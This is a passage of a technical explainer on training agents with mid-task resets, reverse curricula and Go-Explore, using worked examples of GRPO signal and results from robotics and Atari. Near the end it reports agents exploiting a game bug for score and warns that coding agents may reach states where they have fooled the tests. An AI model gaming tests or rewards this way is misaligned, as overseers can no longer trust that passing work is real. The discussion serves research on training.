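# Mid-trajectory resets and reverse curricula for training agents on late-occurring faults

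## What late faults are and why they are rarely practised

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by attempting a task repeatedly and having its attempts scored. Each attempt usually starts at the beginning of the task, so a learner that seldom gets far seldom practises the situations that arise only near the end. Mid-trajectory resets let it practise them by starting an attempt part-way through, from a situation that an earlier run reached. A reverse curriculum is one schedule for such resets, in which training starts close to the goal and the starting point moves back toward the beginning as the learner improves.

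The learner here is usually a language-model agent, which is a language model connected to tools. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes an action, such as a shell command or a file edit. A program executes the action and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops or reaches its step limit. Training normally takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs, where a mistake damages nothing outside.

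Suppose such an agent needs 50 steps to add a new field to the customer records of a web application. By step 40 it has read the code, made its edits and tested them. At step 41 it runs the script that alters the database, and the connection fails halfway through. The agent should reconnect, check which changes went through, and run only the rest, rather than run the whole script again or report that the job is done. A job of this length is not unusual, as the 47 coding runs that *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) lists took between 40 and 100 steps, with a median of 75.

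A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. If it is split at some step, the prefix is the part before the split and the suffix is the part after it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, which in practice is the language model with its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A rollout is one attempt that the policy makes to produce training data. At the end, a checker, such as a set of software tests, gives the attempt a terminal reward. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the usual set-up, in which every step before the last gets a reward of 0 and the last gets 1 for success or 0 for failure. An agent that takes forty good steps and then mishandles the database therefore gets the same 0 as one that goes wrong at step 2.

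A fault is something that goes wrong during the task, whether it comes from the environment or from the agent's own mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, following the engineering tradition in which a fault is a candidate cause, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. The distinction matters because a cause and its symptom can be many steps apart.

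### Three senses of "late"

The failed connection at step 41 could have three quite different histories.

Perhaps the database server restarted at that moment. Nothing in the first forty steps caused the trouble, and the agent may have done all of them perfectly. This is a late fault in the strict sense, because it first occurs near the end of the task. The agent only needs to learn how to respond, so it can practise everything relevant in an episode that begins just after step 40.

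Or perhaps the agent typed the wrong port number into a configuration file at step 6, and nothing tried to connect until step 41. The error message could be identical, but the fault is an early one that surfaces late. An episode that begins after step 40 would then begin with the bad configuration file in place, so the agent could practise diagnosis and repair but not the decision that went wrong, which came 34 steps earlier. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which a command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place before an error message appeared at step 23. A delay of about ten steps was typical of the failed coding runs annotated in the paper.

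In the remaining case, another agent performed the first forty steps, made the port mistake, and left behind its files and history with no warning attached. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this position and measures the takeover depth, the number of steps between the error and the point where the new agent takes over. In the example it is 34. The fault is already present at the new agent's first step, however late that step falls in the task. This matters for training as well as testing, since any starting point taken from another agent's run may carry a hidden fault of this sort, whether or not the trainer intended it.

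### The cost of reaching step 41

Suppose an agent that starts from the beginning has a 95% chance at each step of staying on course to finish. It can make errors and still stay on course, since 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined had recovered from at least one error. The agent's chance of staying on course for the forty steps it takes to reach the database step is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

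The cost in steps follows from the same figure. Assume that an attempt ends at its first failure. Step 1 always takes place, step 2 takes place with probability 0.95, step 3 with probability 0.95², and so on, so the average attempt at getting through forty steps uses

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95³⁹ = (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 17.4 steps.

It takes about 7.8 attempts to produce one arrival, and 7.8 × 17.4 comes to about 136 steps. An agent that starts from a restart state, a mid-task state in which a training episode begins, spends no steps on arriving. If the restart state sits just after step 40, the whole episode takes about 10 steps at most. (Restoring the state has a price of its own, in computing time and storage.)

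The figure of 136 steps is, if anything, too low for ordinary training, because agents rarely stop when they have failed. Only 18% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' collection ended soon after the point from which the agent never recovered. If every attempt ran to its full 50 steps, each arrival would take about 389. Weaker agents also need far more steps per arrival, about 667 at 90% survival per step compared with about 49 at 99%.

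A constant risk per step is a simplification. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar model for whole tasks, in which the risk of failure is the same for every minute a human would need to do the work. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual curve of success against task length can't establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling risk. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. In one of the two data releases that Zhao reanalysed, they suggest, under some untestable assumptions, that the risk does not fall.

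Late practice is limited whichever side of this dispute is right. A 95% success rate per step gives a 7.7% chance of completing all 50 steps. With that overall chance held fixed, about 10% of attempts pass step 40 if accumulated risk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so that most failures come early. The share rises to about 19% if accumulated risk grows with the square, so that failures bunch toward the end.

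Errors also cluster, which the simple power law ignores. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, when its short-task success rate predicted 33%, and attributes such gaps to agents persisting in their mistakes. But the average over the study's ten models fell more gently than the power law suggests, so the 13% is only a rough illustration of scale.

### Why identical outcomes teach nothing

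Agents rarely reach late faults during training, and under the most common training method, they often learn nothing when they do.

That method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and which, according to *Tev* (2026), most recent training pipelines for agents use. Its central quantity is the advantage: how much better an action turned out than the average outcome from the same situation. Older methods estimate that average with a second neural network, often about as large as the policy itself. GRPO does without one. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group serves as the yardstick:

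advantage of attempt *i* = (reward of attempt *i* − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. In a group of eight attempts with one success, the average reward is 0.125, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38.

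If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the reward-driven part of the update vanishes whenever all rewards in a group are equal. (Other parts, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, may remain.) A group of eight successes is therefore just as uninformative, but eight failures are worse because they contain no successful behaviour to reinforce, as *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) points out. One popular remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This keeps the updates informative, but generating the discarded attempts still takes compute.

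How often is a group mixed? If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all eight fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸ and all eight succeed with probability *p*⁸. The chance of a mixed group is whatever is left:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ − *p*⁸.

At a success chance of 2% this comes to about 15%. At 50%, where the formula reaches its maximum, it is 99%.

The 2% is close to what the running example would produce. If the agent has a 13% chance of getting through the first forty steps, a 25% chance of then handling the broken connection correctly, and a 63% chance of surviving the last nine steps, its overall chance of success is 2.0%. About 85 groups in every hundred would then contribute nothing, and the trainer would wait on average between six and seven groups, or more than fifty full attempts, for the first one containing both a success and a failure.

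Even the mixed groups provide little information about step 41. On average only one attempt in a group of eight gets that far. Two or more get there in barely more than a quarter of groups, and two is the minimum needed to compare a good response to the fault with a bad one. GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. An attempt that reached the database and then failed gets the same −0.38 as one that failed immediately; *Tev* makes this criticism about near-misses in general. The forty sound steps before the failure are penalised too.

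### What a restart needs

One solution is to change the reward to give partial credit for progress, as *Tev* does. Restart methods keep the reward and change where episodes begin. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formal description of a task, in which the distribution of initial states is separate from the available actions, the environment's rules and the reward. A restart replaces only that distribution, so every restart method needs a way to return to a mid-task state and a rule for choosing which one.

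Returning to an earlier state is complicated for a language-model agent because the state has two parts. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that the trainer must recover both the context the policy sees and the environment in which its actions take effect. In the database example, the context is the record of forty commands and their outputs, and the environment is the edited files, the running server and the database. If the trainer restored only the record, the agent's context would include edits that no longer exist. A trainer can rebuild the environment by replaying the recorded actions, if they have the same effects every time, or by restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the sandbox.

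The choice of state determines what the agent practises and whether the groups provide any signal. The table shows both for the running example, under the same assumptions as before.

| Where the episode begins | Chance of success | Groups of eight with mixed outcomes | Does the agent have to handle the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2% | 15% | Yes, if it gets that far |
| After step 20 | 6% | 37% | Yes, if it gets that far |
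| After step 40 | 16% | 75% | Yes, at once |
| After step 41, with the fault already dealt with | 63% | 97% | No |

Choosing the starting point with the most mixed groups would select the last row, which gives the agent no practice on the broken connection. Always using the original start would keep the fault in the task, but the agent would almost never reach it. The best starting point also changes during training. Once the agent handles the fault four times in five, its chance of success from step 40 is about 50% and nearly every group is mixed. If it later succeeds almost every time, the groups become uniform again, this time with successes, and further episodes from that state are wasted.

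## Reverse curricula: starting near the goal and moving back

Reverse curricula work because success from one starting point makes the one before it easier to learn.

### A ten-step corridor

A simple example is a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 10 and a reward of 1 only at position 10. At every other position, the agent chooses between two actions. One moves it forward a step, and the other ends the attempt with no reward. An untrained agent chooses at random, so from position 0 it picks the forward action ten times in a row about once in 1,024 attempts.

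From position 8, the agent needs only two more correct steps and succeeds a quarter of the time. About 90% of groups of eight attempts from there contain both a success and a failure, compared with 0.8% from position 0. Suppose training from position 8 raises the success rate there to 90%.

The trainer now moves the start to position 6. An untrained agent would succeed from here about 6% of the time (one attempt in 16). This agent still has to guess at positions 6 and 7, but if it guesses both correctly, it finishes from position 8 nine times in ten. Its chance of success is therefore ¼ × 0.9 = 22.5%, and 87% of groups are mixed, compared with 40% for the untrained agent.

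The reward also reflects more accurately whether the two new choices were correct. An untrained agent that chose correctly at positions 6 and 7 would still fail three times in four, and training on those failures would make the correct choices less likely. After practice at position 8, an agent that chooses correctly at 6 and 7 fails only one time in ten.

When the success rate from position 6 reaches 90%, the agent's chance of success from position 4 starts at the same 22.5%, as it later does from positions 2 and 0. The agent never faces the original odds of one in 1,024 because each move back is short. If the trainer jumped from position 8 straight to position 0, the agent would have eight choices left to guess and a 0.35% chance of success.

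The database agent would benefit in the same way. It succeeds 63% of the time when it starts just after step 41, with the broken connection already handled. If practice from that point raised the figure to 90%, its success rate from just after step 40 would rise from 16% to 22.5% before it had learned anything about broken connections.

All this assumes that the agent does not forget what it learned at position 8 while it trains elsewhere, and that position 8 is the same situation whether the agent walked there or started there, but either assumption can fail in a real task.

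### Learning from easy missions

An early version of the idea comes from robot football. In *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996) wanted a small wheeled robot with a camera to learn to shoot a ball into a goal. The reward was 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise. When they first started a simulated robot from arbitrary positions, it nearly always left the field without scoring, and a week of computing produced no working policy. They then tried a method they called "learning from easy missions". They sorted the starting positions by how large the goal looked in the camera image, a rough measure of distance, and trained on large views first, then medium, then small.

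Their analysis uses a chain of *k* states with *m* possible actions in each. In the worst case, a robot that starts at the far end needs *m*ᵏ trials to reach the goal once, and that success teaches it only about the state next to the goal. A robot that starts next to the goal and moves back one state at a time needs at most *m* trials per state, or *m* × *k* in total. For the ten-step corridor, that is 1,024 against 20. (Later papers describe the saving as exponential to quadratic. They count steps, and attempts from further back take more of them.)

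Asada and colleagues tracked the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring, and moved training to the next set of starts when the sum of these estimates had almost stopped changing. In simulation this happened after about 1.5 million and 4.7 million time steps. A million steps would take a real robot about nine hours. A run that never moved past the easiest starts ended with estimates only slightly lower. Much of the gain therefore came from having some easy starts at all.

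The real robot scored in about 60% of nearly 100 tests. A controller built with knowledge of the camera and wheels succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the learned policy. The robot's achievement was learning the task only from scoring goals.

### Growing starts outward from the goal

Asada and colleagues had to order the starting states themselves. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) generated the order automatically from a single finished state, such as a key already turned in its lock.

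Their method rests on the success probability of a start. For a policy π, a start *s*₀ and a limit of *T* steps, this is

*R*(π, *s*₀) = P(the agent reaches the goal within *T* steps, starting from *s*₀ and following π).

A "good start" for the current policy πᵢ is one from which the agent succeeds sometimes but not always:

*R*min < *R*(πᵢ, *s*₀) < *R*max, with *R*min = 0.1 and *R*max = 0.9.

The algorithm begins with a list that contains only the goal state, and repeats the following steps.

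1. Pick a state from the list, reset the simulator to it, take 50 random actions, and add every state visited to the list. Continue until the list holds 10,000 states, then draw 200 of them at random.
2. Add 100 starts from a store of earlier good starts, so that the agent does not forget what it has learned.
3. Run the policy from these starts and update it five times with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method.
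4. Estimate each start's success rate from those same runs. Keep the starts between the two bounds, copy them into the store, and use them as the list for the next round.

The random actions in step 1 ensure that every proposed start is physically possible. Randomly changing a robot arm's joint angles, even slightly, could put the arm inside a solid object, but the arm can't get there using its own motors.

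The estimates in step 4 are crude. Each update used 50,000 time steps, and most tasks allowed up to 500 steps per attempt, so five updates could involve as few as 500 attempts, or fewer than two per start. Florensa and colleagues found these estimates good enough, and better ones would have required many extra runs.

In the corridor, these bounds would exclude position 6 while its success rate was 6% and admit it once practice at position 8 had raised the rate to 22.5%. With training groups of eight, 57% of groups are mixed when a start's success rate is at either bound, and more are mixed when it is between them. But the bounds select starts only by difficulty, so in the database example they would still accept the start that skips the fault.

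The method needs three things to be true:

- The trainer can reset the agent to any state.
- The trainer knows at least one goal state.
- Random actions can lead from the goal to every start of interest, and from every such start back to the goal.

Florensa and colleagues tested the reverse curriculum on two simulated mazes and two tasks for a simulated arm with seven joints. One arm task was to fit a ring over a tight peg, and the other was to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees, push it forward and turn it back. A comparison policy, trained from starts spread evenly over the whole region around the goal, succeeded from about 10% of starts on the ring task and 2% on the key task. Even the 10% overstates what it learned, since the ring was already on the peg in about 14% of the test starts for that task. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts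 on both tasks.

Two further comparisons show that moving outward from the goal helps by itself and that selecting starts by success rate adds to the benefit. When Florensa and colleagues expanded from all recent starts, without checking success rates, the agent learned more slowly than with the full method but still did better than with evenly spread starts. When they searched all of one simple maze for starts with success rates within the bounds, the agent learned even faster than with the full method, but the search took orders of magnitude more samples.

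Selection by success rate has since become useful without any backward order. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) replaces the two sharp bounds with a smooth weight. Apart from a tiny constant, a start with success rate *p* gets the weight

*w* = *p*^(κ*t*) × (1 − *p*)^(κ(1 − *t*)),

which peaks when *p* equals a target rate *t* (0.5 for assembly tasks) and falls away faster when κ is larger. The constant keeps every start in occasional use, so the estimates stay current. With about a million simulations running in parallel, robots trained this way assembled a nut and bolt 70% of the time, against 6% for evenly chosen starts. On an easier task, fitting a rod into a hole, both approaches reached about 98% once there were enough simulations.

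### Following a demonstration backward

Random walks suit robot arms better than many other tasks. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2019) tried them in grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions, and found that the walks often led straight back to the goal. On one level this happened 34% of the time from one step away. In a software task, by contrast, random shell commands run after a database change has finished are very unlikely to produce a half-finished one.

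A demonstration avoids both problems because it is a series of states that someone has already passed through on the way to the goal. The trainer saves those states and starts the agent from ones near the goal, then from progressively earlier ones.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, applied a reverse curriculum to an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding traps. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one run of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They stored the run's game states, actions and rewards.

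Every training episode began from a stored state, at first close to the end of the recorded demonstration. The starting point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game. The agent had a memory of recent events, which would have been empty after a reset, so the researchers filled it by replaying the actions just before the starting point. They excluded those actions from training because the agent had not chosen them. The prefixes given to language-model agents likewise need to be excluded from training.

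The trained agent scored 74,500, compared with the previous best published result of 41,098. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after some time, a feature Salimans and Chen had not known about. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they couldn't repeat it to check the method's reliability. They also tested the method on a toy problem that works like the corridor above. The number of steps needed grew exponentially with the problem's length when episodes began at the start, and quadratically when they began from demonstration states. Go-Explore, a method built on an archive of visited states, later used the same backward training for its final stage.

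In the same year, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) tried a simpler scheme, *Backplay*, which stores only the demonstrator's sequence of states, without the actions, and moves the starting point back on a fixed schedule. In the maze experiments, episodes began fewer than 4 steps from the end for the first 350 rounds of training, 4 to 7 steps for the next 350, and so on back to the original start.

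Their analysis shows why the moves must be small. Let *M* be the greatest distance from the goal, *m* the size of each move, and α the chance that a step takes the agent closer to the goal. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

(*M*² / *m*) × α^(−*m*) with Backplay, and at least *M* × α^(−*M*/2) without it.

The exponential cost is still there, but it depends on the length of one move instead of the length of the task.

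After 2,000 rounds on 100 mazes, agents that always began at the original start had learned nothing useful. With the shortest paths as demonstrations, Backplay agents came within five steps of the best route on all the mazes, compared with 91% for agents that began at random points along the same paths and 51% for the method of Florensa and colleagues. But when the demonstrations were five steps longer than necessary, agents that began at random points did slightly better than Backplay agents, at 98% against 94%. In the mazes, then, the backward order mainly made learning faster.

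The order mattered much more in Pommerman, a four-player game in which the players try to blow one another up. When rewarded only for winning, Backplay agents learned to beat strong opponents, while agents that began at random points or at the original start learned almost nothing. After training on 100 boards, the Backplay agent won 416 of 1,000 games on ten boards it had never seen, whereas four equally matched players would win at most 250 each. Its win rate ranged from 18% on one of these boards to 85% on another.

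*Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency* (Tao, Shukla and colleagues, 2024) uses several demonstrations, each with its own starting point, because a single demonstration covers only a narrow part of a varied task. The method stores the demonstrations' simulator states, so that episodes can begin from them, and keeps their actions as training data. When the agent succeeds three times in a row from a demonstration's starting point, that point moves back by four or eight steps. Episodes that begin near the goal have a shorter time limit, which saves computation on attempts that have gone wrong.

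When the agent can finish from the beginning of every demonstration, a forward stage begins. It draws 1,000 starts from the task's normal range and prioritizes those where the agent sometimes succeeds, then those where it never does, and last those it has mastered. The agent gradually learns to succeed from starts beyond the demonstrated ones.

Tao and colleagues report that, with five demonstrations per task, this approach reached 70.5% success on a set of difficult simulated assembly and stacking tasks. A strong earlier method that learned from the same demonstrations without resets scored 0%. On a set of easier arm tasks, the two methods scored 95.2% and 65.7%. The team also tested the ordering by itself, measuring how many steps an agent took to master the beginnings of five demonstrations. The agent needed about 241,000 steps with a separate starting point for each demonstration and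 about 415,000 with one shared schedule. When episodes began at random points along the demonstrations, it still had not mastered the beginnings after a million steps.

### How much success to wait for

These methods differ widely in how much success they require before the start moves back. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which trains simulated robots from 20 demonstrations, has the strictest rule of the group. It moves the start back only after the agent has succeeded in nine of its last ten attempts from the current start. It ends the reverse stage once the agent has succeeded from the beginning of half the demonstrations.

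The table applies each rule to the corridor agent at position 8, before training (25% success) and after it (90%). Each entry is the chance that the agent passes a single check.

| Method | When the start moves back | Passes at 25% success | Passes at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen | At least 20% of a large batch match the demonstrator | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Tao and colleagues | Three successes in a row | 1.6% | 73% |
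| *DiscoDemo* | Nine successes in the last ten attempts | 0.003% | 74% |
| Resnick and colleagues | At fixed points in training | Regardless of success | Regardless of success |

Salimans and Chen report that a fixed schedule did not work well on Montezuma's Revenge and that adjusting the start to the agent's performance was crucial. Resnick and colleagues, by contrast, found that waiting for a set success rate worked but was too slow. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Salimans and Chen's 20% threshold is so low that the agent hardly has to wait. Both suggest that an agent can move on long before it has mastered a starting point. Resnick and colleagues consider moving too early the more serious mistake, because they saw training suffer when the start moved back too quickly but not when it moved too slowly.

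### Where reverse curricula fail or add little

Some tasks are easy enough to learn without a reverse curriculum. In the grid worlds of Srinivasan and colleagues, an agent learned to walk to a red ball in about 3.5 million frames with ordinary training and 4.2 million with a reverse curriculum. On a level where it had to fetch an object from behind a locked door, the agent never succeeded with ordinary training but learned in 1.5 million frames with the reverse curriculum.

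In the same experiments, the curriculum did poorly with long demonstrations. On two large levels, where demonstrations averaged just over 50 steps and the longest exceeded 200, it slowed learning on one and prevented it on the other, while ordinary training solved both. The curriculum had a separate stage for every step of the longest demonstration, and merging stages did not help much. This is a relevant warning for coding agents, which often take 40 to 100 steps, although Salimans and Chen succeeded with a far longer demonstration using an enormous amount of compute.

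The random-walk version fails when a step is irreversible. If a robot has broken an object or an agent has deleted a file without a backup, no series of random actions will lead back to the earlier state. Resnick and colleagues raise this objection to Florensa's method, using breakable objects as an example. A demonstration avoids this problem because the trainer saves the earlier states before the irreversible step. However, the trainer must still be able to restore them, which is why Tao and colleagues restrict their method to simulators.

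The choice of demonstrations can affect how well training works, though they don't have to be perfect. The Montezuma's Revenge agent outscored its demonstrator, and many maze agents found shorter routes than the ones they trained on. But Resnick and colleagues describe a maze where they would expect Backplay to do worse than ordinary training, because the demonstration enters a dead-end region and early episodes all start there, far from a much better route. When Tao and colleagues trained a robot to insert a peg, one set of five demonstrations led to success in all five training runs, while another left three of five runs close to zero after two million steps. They could not explain why the second set was harder.

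An agent can also learn a demonstrated route without learning to cope when it strays from it. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000. On two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, they found no settings that worked all the way back to the start. For late faults there is a more basic limit. If the connection never failed during the demonstration, none of the saved states contains a failed connection, and moving the start back through them will not create one. The trainer has to record runs in which the fault occurred or inject it after the restart. (Demonstrated states also bias what the agent learns, even when they do contain the fault.)

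*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain mathematically why the benefits vary so much. It analyzes a learner that chooses one number per attempt and gets more reward the closer that number is to a target. If the reward is dense, meaning that it gives useful feedback at any distance, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the initial distance. Starting a hundred times further away therefore makes little difference, and a curriculum helps little.

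If the reward is sparse, so that the learner earns almost nothing unless it lands near the target, the time in the simplest version grows roughly as

*e*^(*d*²/2) / *d*²,

where *d* is the initial distance divided by the effective width of the target. Going from *d* = 4 to *d* = 6 multiplies the time by almost 10,000. A curriculum that begins with a wide target avoids most of that cost. Sparse rewards do not always make one necessary, however. When the learner also had to adjust to varied inputs, the learning process itself sometimes widened the effective target, and the time then grew far more slowly.

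The analysis also shows that doing almost nothing can become a stable strategy if effort is penalized. Vastola and colleagues call this quitting. A learner that starts near this strategy may never move away from it, because small changes only make its results worse. The useful curricula in their model begin with a target so wide that quitting is not stable, and narrow it only after the learner has moved away. If the target narrows too soon, the learner still gets stuck.

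This supports reverse curricula only indirectly. Each attempt in the model is a single action, and the curricula change how much the learner explores or how varied its inputs are, not where an episode begins. But Pommerman, a game of up to 800 steps, contains a similar trap. A bomb can kill the player who lays it, so agents that always began at the original start learned to avoid bombs, even though they needed them to beat competent opponents. Backplay agents, which began close to the end of games that the demonstrator had won, learned to use bombs.

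## Go-Explore: returning to archived states

A reverse curriculum starts from a finished state or a demonstration, but for many tasks the trainer has neither. Go-Explore, an algorithm first developed for Atari games, collects mid-task states from its own attempts. It keeps an archive of the states it has visited and repeatedly returns to one of them to explore further. The archive can therefore include states with faults that no demonstrator encountered.

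### Detachment and derailment

Before Go-Explore, the leading approach to games with rare rewards was to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus for a state shrinks as the agent revisits it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argued that this approach fails largely because of two problems they named detachment and derailment.

Detachment means that the agent loses track of a promising area. Suppose it starts between two mazes, explores half of the west one, then wanders by chance into the east one and explores all of it. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but nothing draws the agent back because it has already used up the bonuses on the way there. Training in the east maze may also have overwritten the behaviour that took it to the edge of the unexplored half.

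Derailment means the agent can't get back to a state even though training still rewards it for doing so. Algorithms usually explore by adding random actions throughout an attempt, including on the way to the place worth exploring. If one action in twenty is random, a route of 40 precise steps has a 13% chance of success, the same as the database agent's first 40 steps. Less randomness makes the return more reliable but leaves less exploration once the agent arrives.

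Go-Explore stores promising states so that it can't lose them, and it adds no deliberate randomness until it has returned to one.

### How the archive works

An Atari game has too many states to store, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into cells and keeps one state per cell. The simplest version shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with only a few brightness levels, and puts screens that then look identical in the same cell. Other versions define a cell by facts about the game, such as the character's room and position and the keys it holds. If cells are too broad, the algorithm discards new situations because it treats them as old ones, and if they are too narrow, the archive fills up with near-duplicates.

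At first the archive holds only the game's initial state. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Select a cell at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Return to the state stored for that cell.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions. (Each has a 95% chance of repeating the one before, which keeps the character moving in a consistent direction.)
4. Update the archive. A new cell goes in with its saved state, the actions that led there and the score so far. If the cell is already there, the new route replaces the old one when it scores higher, or when it gets the same score in fewer steps.

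The weights favour neglected cells. In the version that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, tested on Atari, the weight of a cell is

*W* = 1 / √(*C* + 1),

where *C* is the number of exploration rounds that have visited it. A cell visited once has a weight of 0.71 and a cell visited 99 times has a weight of 0.1, so the algorithm picks the newer one about seven times as often.

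In the ten-step corridor, an algorithm that always returned to the furthest position reached so far would lose one action but no progress with each wrong guess. At even odds, it would need 20 actions on average to make ten correct guesses, compared with about 1,024 attempts from position 0. Go-Explore would need somewhat more than 20 actions because its weights also send it back to earlier positions.

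Whether the archive keeps late faults depends on how the trainer defines a cell. If a cell in the database task records only which files the agent has edited, a half-changed database and an intact one fall into the same cell, and the archive keeps whichever state has the better score or the shorter route. Neither state has earned any reward yet, so the archive keeps the half-changed database only if the agent reached it in fewer steps. If cells also recorded the condition of the database, the two states would fall into different cells and the archive would keep both.

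### Restoring the simulator or walking back

The quickest way to return to an archived state is to restore a saved copy of the simulator. In the 2019 experiments, this cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold compared with replaying the recorded actions.

The alternative is to train a policy that can return to any cell. In the 2021 version, Ecoffet and colleagues found that such a policy performed poorly when given only a distant destination, so they had it follow the chain of cells that had led there before, with a reward of 1 for each cell reached and 3 for the last. This approach works without a restorable simulator and copes with randomness during training. The policy also improves exploration, because an agent that has learned to cross an obstacle doesn't have to rediscover how through random actions. By the end of training, exploring with the policy had found about four times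 as many new cells as taking random actions.

But returning to a state by following a policy uses up steps. With cells defined by facts about the game, the policy-based version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 1,731,645 for the version that restored the simulator. On Pitfall, a treasure-hunting game, the averages were 20,093 and 102,571. The policy-based agents were still improving when their runs ended, so the gap might have narrowed with more training.

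Language-model agents can learn a similar skill. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trains them to undo their own steps. A teacher model takes a state and the one before it and proposes an action to return to the earlier one. The example enters the training set only if the action restores that earlier state. Like random walks, this method fails when a step is irreversible.

### Why a second phase is needed

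When Go-Explore returns to a state by restoring the simulator, it produces recorded action sequences rather than a policy. In the corridor, its output would be a list of ten forward actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the list can contain thousands of button presses, each correct only if every hazard is exactly where it was in the original run.

Such a list of actions fails easily when the game varies. The standard Atari tests add randomness, for example by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action in place of the new one. In the 2019 experiments, the game could also begin with up to 30 idle frames, which changed the hazards' positions. One mistimed jump then puts the character somewhere the recording does not cover, and the remaining actions no longer make sense.

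The second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, turns the recordings into a policy that can react. It trains the agent backward through the recordings using Salimans and Chen's method, with randomness added to the game. Because this method does not require the agent to copy the recorded actions, the agent can learn to recover from a mistimed jump.

Ecoffet and colleagues found that robustification was more reliable with several recordings than with one. When they trained on single recordings that completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, only 40% of attempts succeeded. All five attempts succeeded when they gave the agent ten recordings at once.

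This split assumes that randomness matters only in the final test. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that trains in simulation, but it complicates comparisons with other algorithms, most of which had to handle randomness throughout training.

### Results on Atari games and a robot arm

The 2021 experiments focused on eleven Atari games that were hard to explore or in which algorithms still scored below humans. The table shows four of these games, with cells defined by shrunken screen images. The earlier algorithms in the table are those that were tested under the same random conditions and did not use demonstrations.

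| Game | Best earlier algorithm | Average human | Recordings found by exploring | Policy after robustification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,351 | 13,385 | 7,588 |

The final policies beat the average human on all eleven games. Salimans and Chen's backward training had failed on Gravitar and Pitfall, but Go-Explore's second phase succeeded on both using a modified version of that method and ten machine-made recordings. The Gravitar score still fell by almost half when randomness was added, so a good recording does not guarantee an equally good policy.

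These results took a great deal of simulated play. For each final policy, the researchers used recordings from ten exploration runs of 2 billion frames each, and robustification took another 10 billion frames on most games. But exploration needed little compute per frame because it used no neural network. In the 2019 experiments, 57% of exploration runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, taking about 11 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores.

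In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the highest-scoring recording in the 2019 archive used a bug that keeps the character in a treasure room where gems keep appearing. The researchers had to remove those recordings before training. An archive for coding agents has the same risk if its highest-scoring states include ones where the agent has fooled the tests.

The robot experiment gave a reward only when a simulated arm placed an object on a chosen shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. An agent that earned bonuses for unfamiliar states found none in 2 billion and never learned to grasp the object reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to derailment. Go-Explore recorded successful attempts for every shelf within 20 million frames, and robustification produced a reliable policy in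 198 of 200 runs.

### Restart memories

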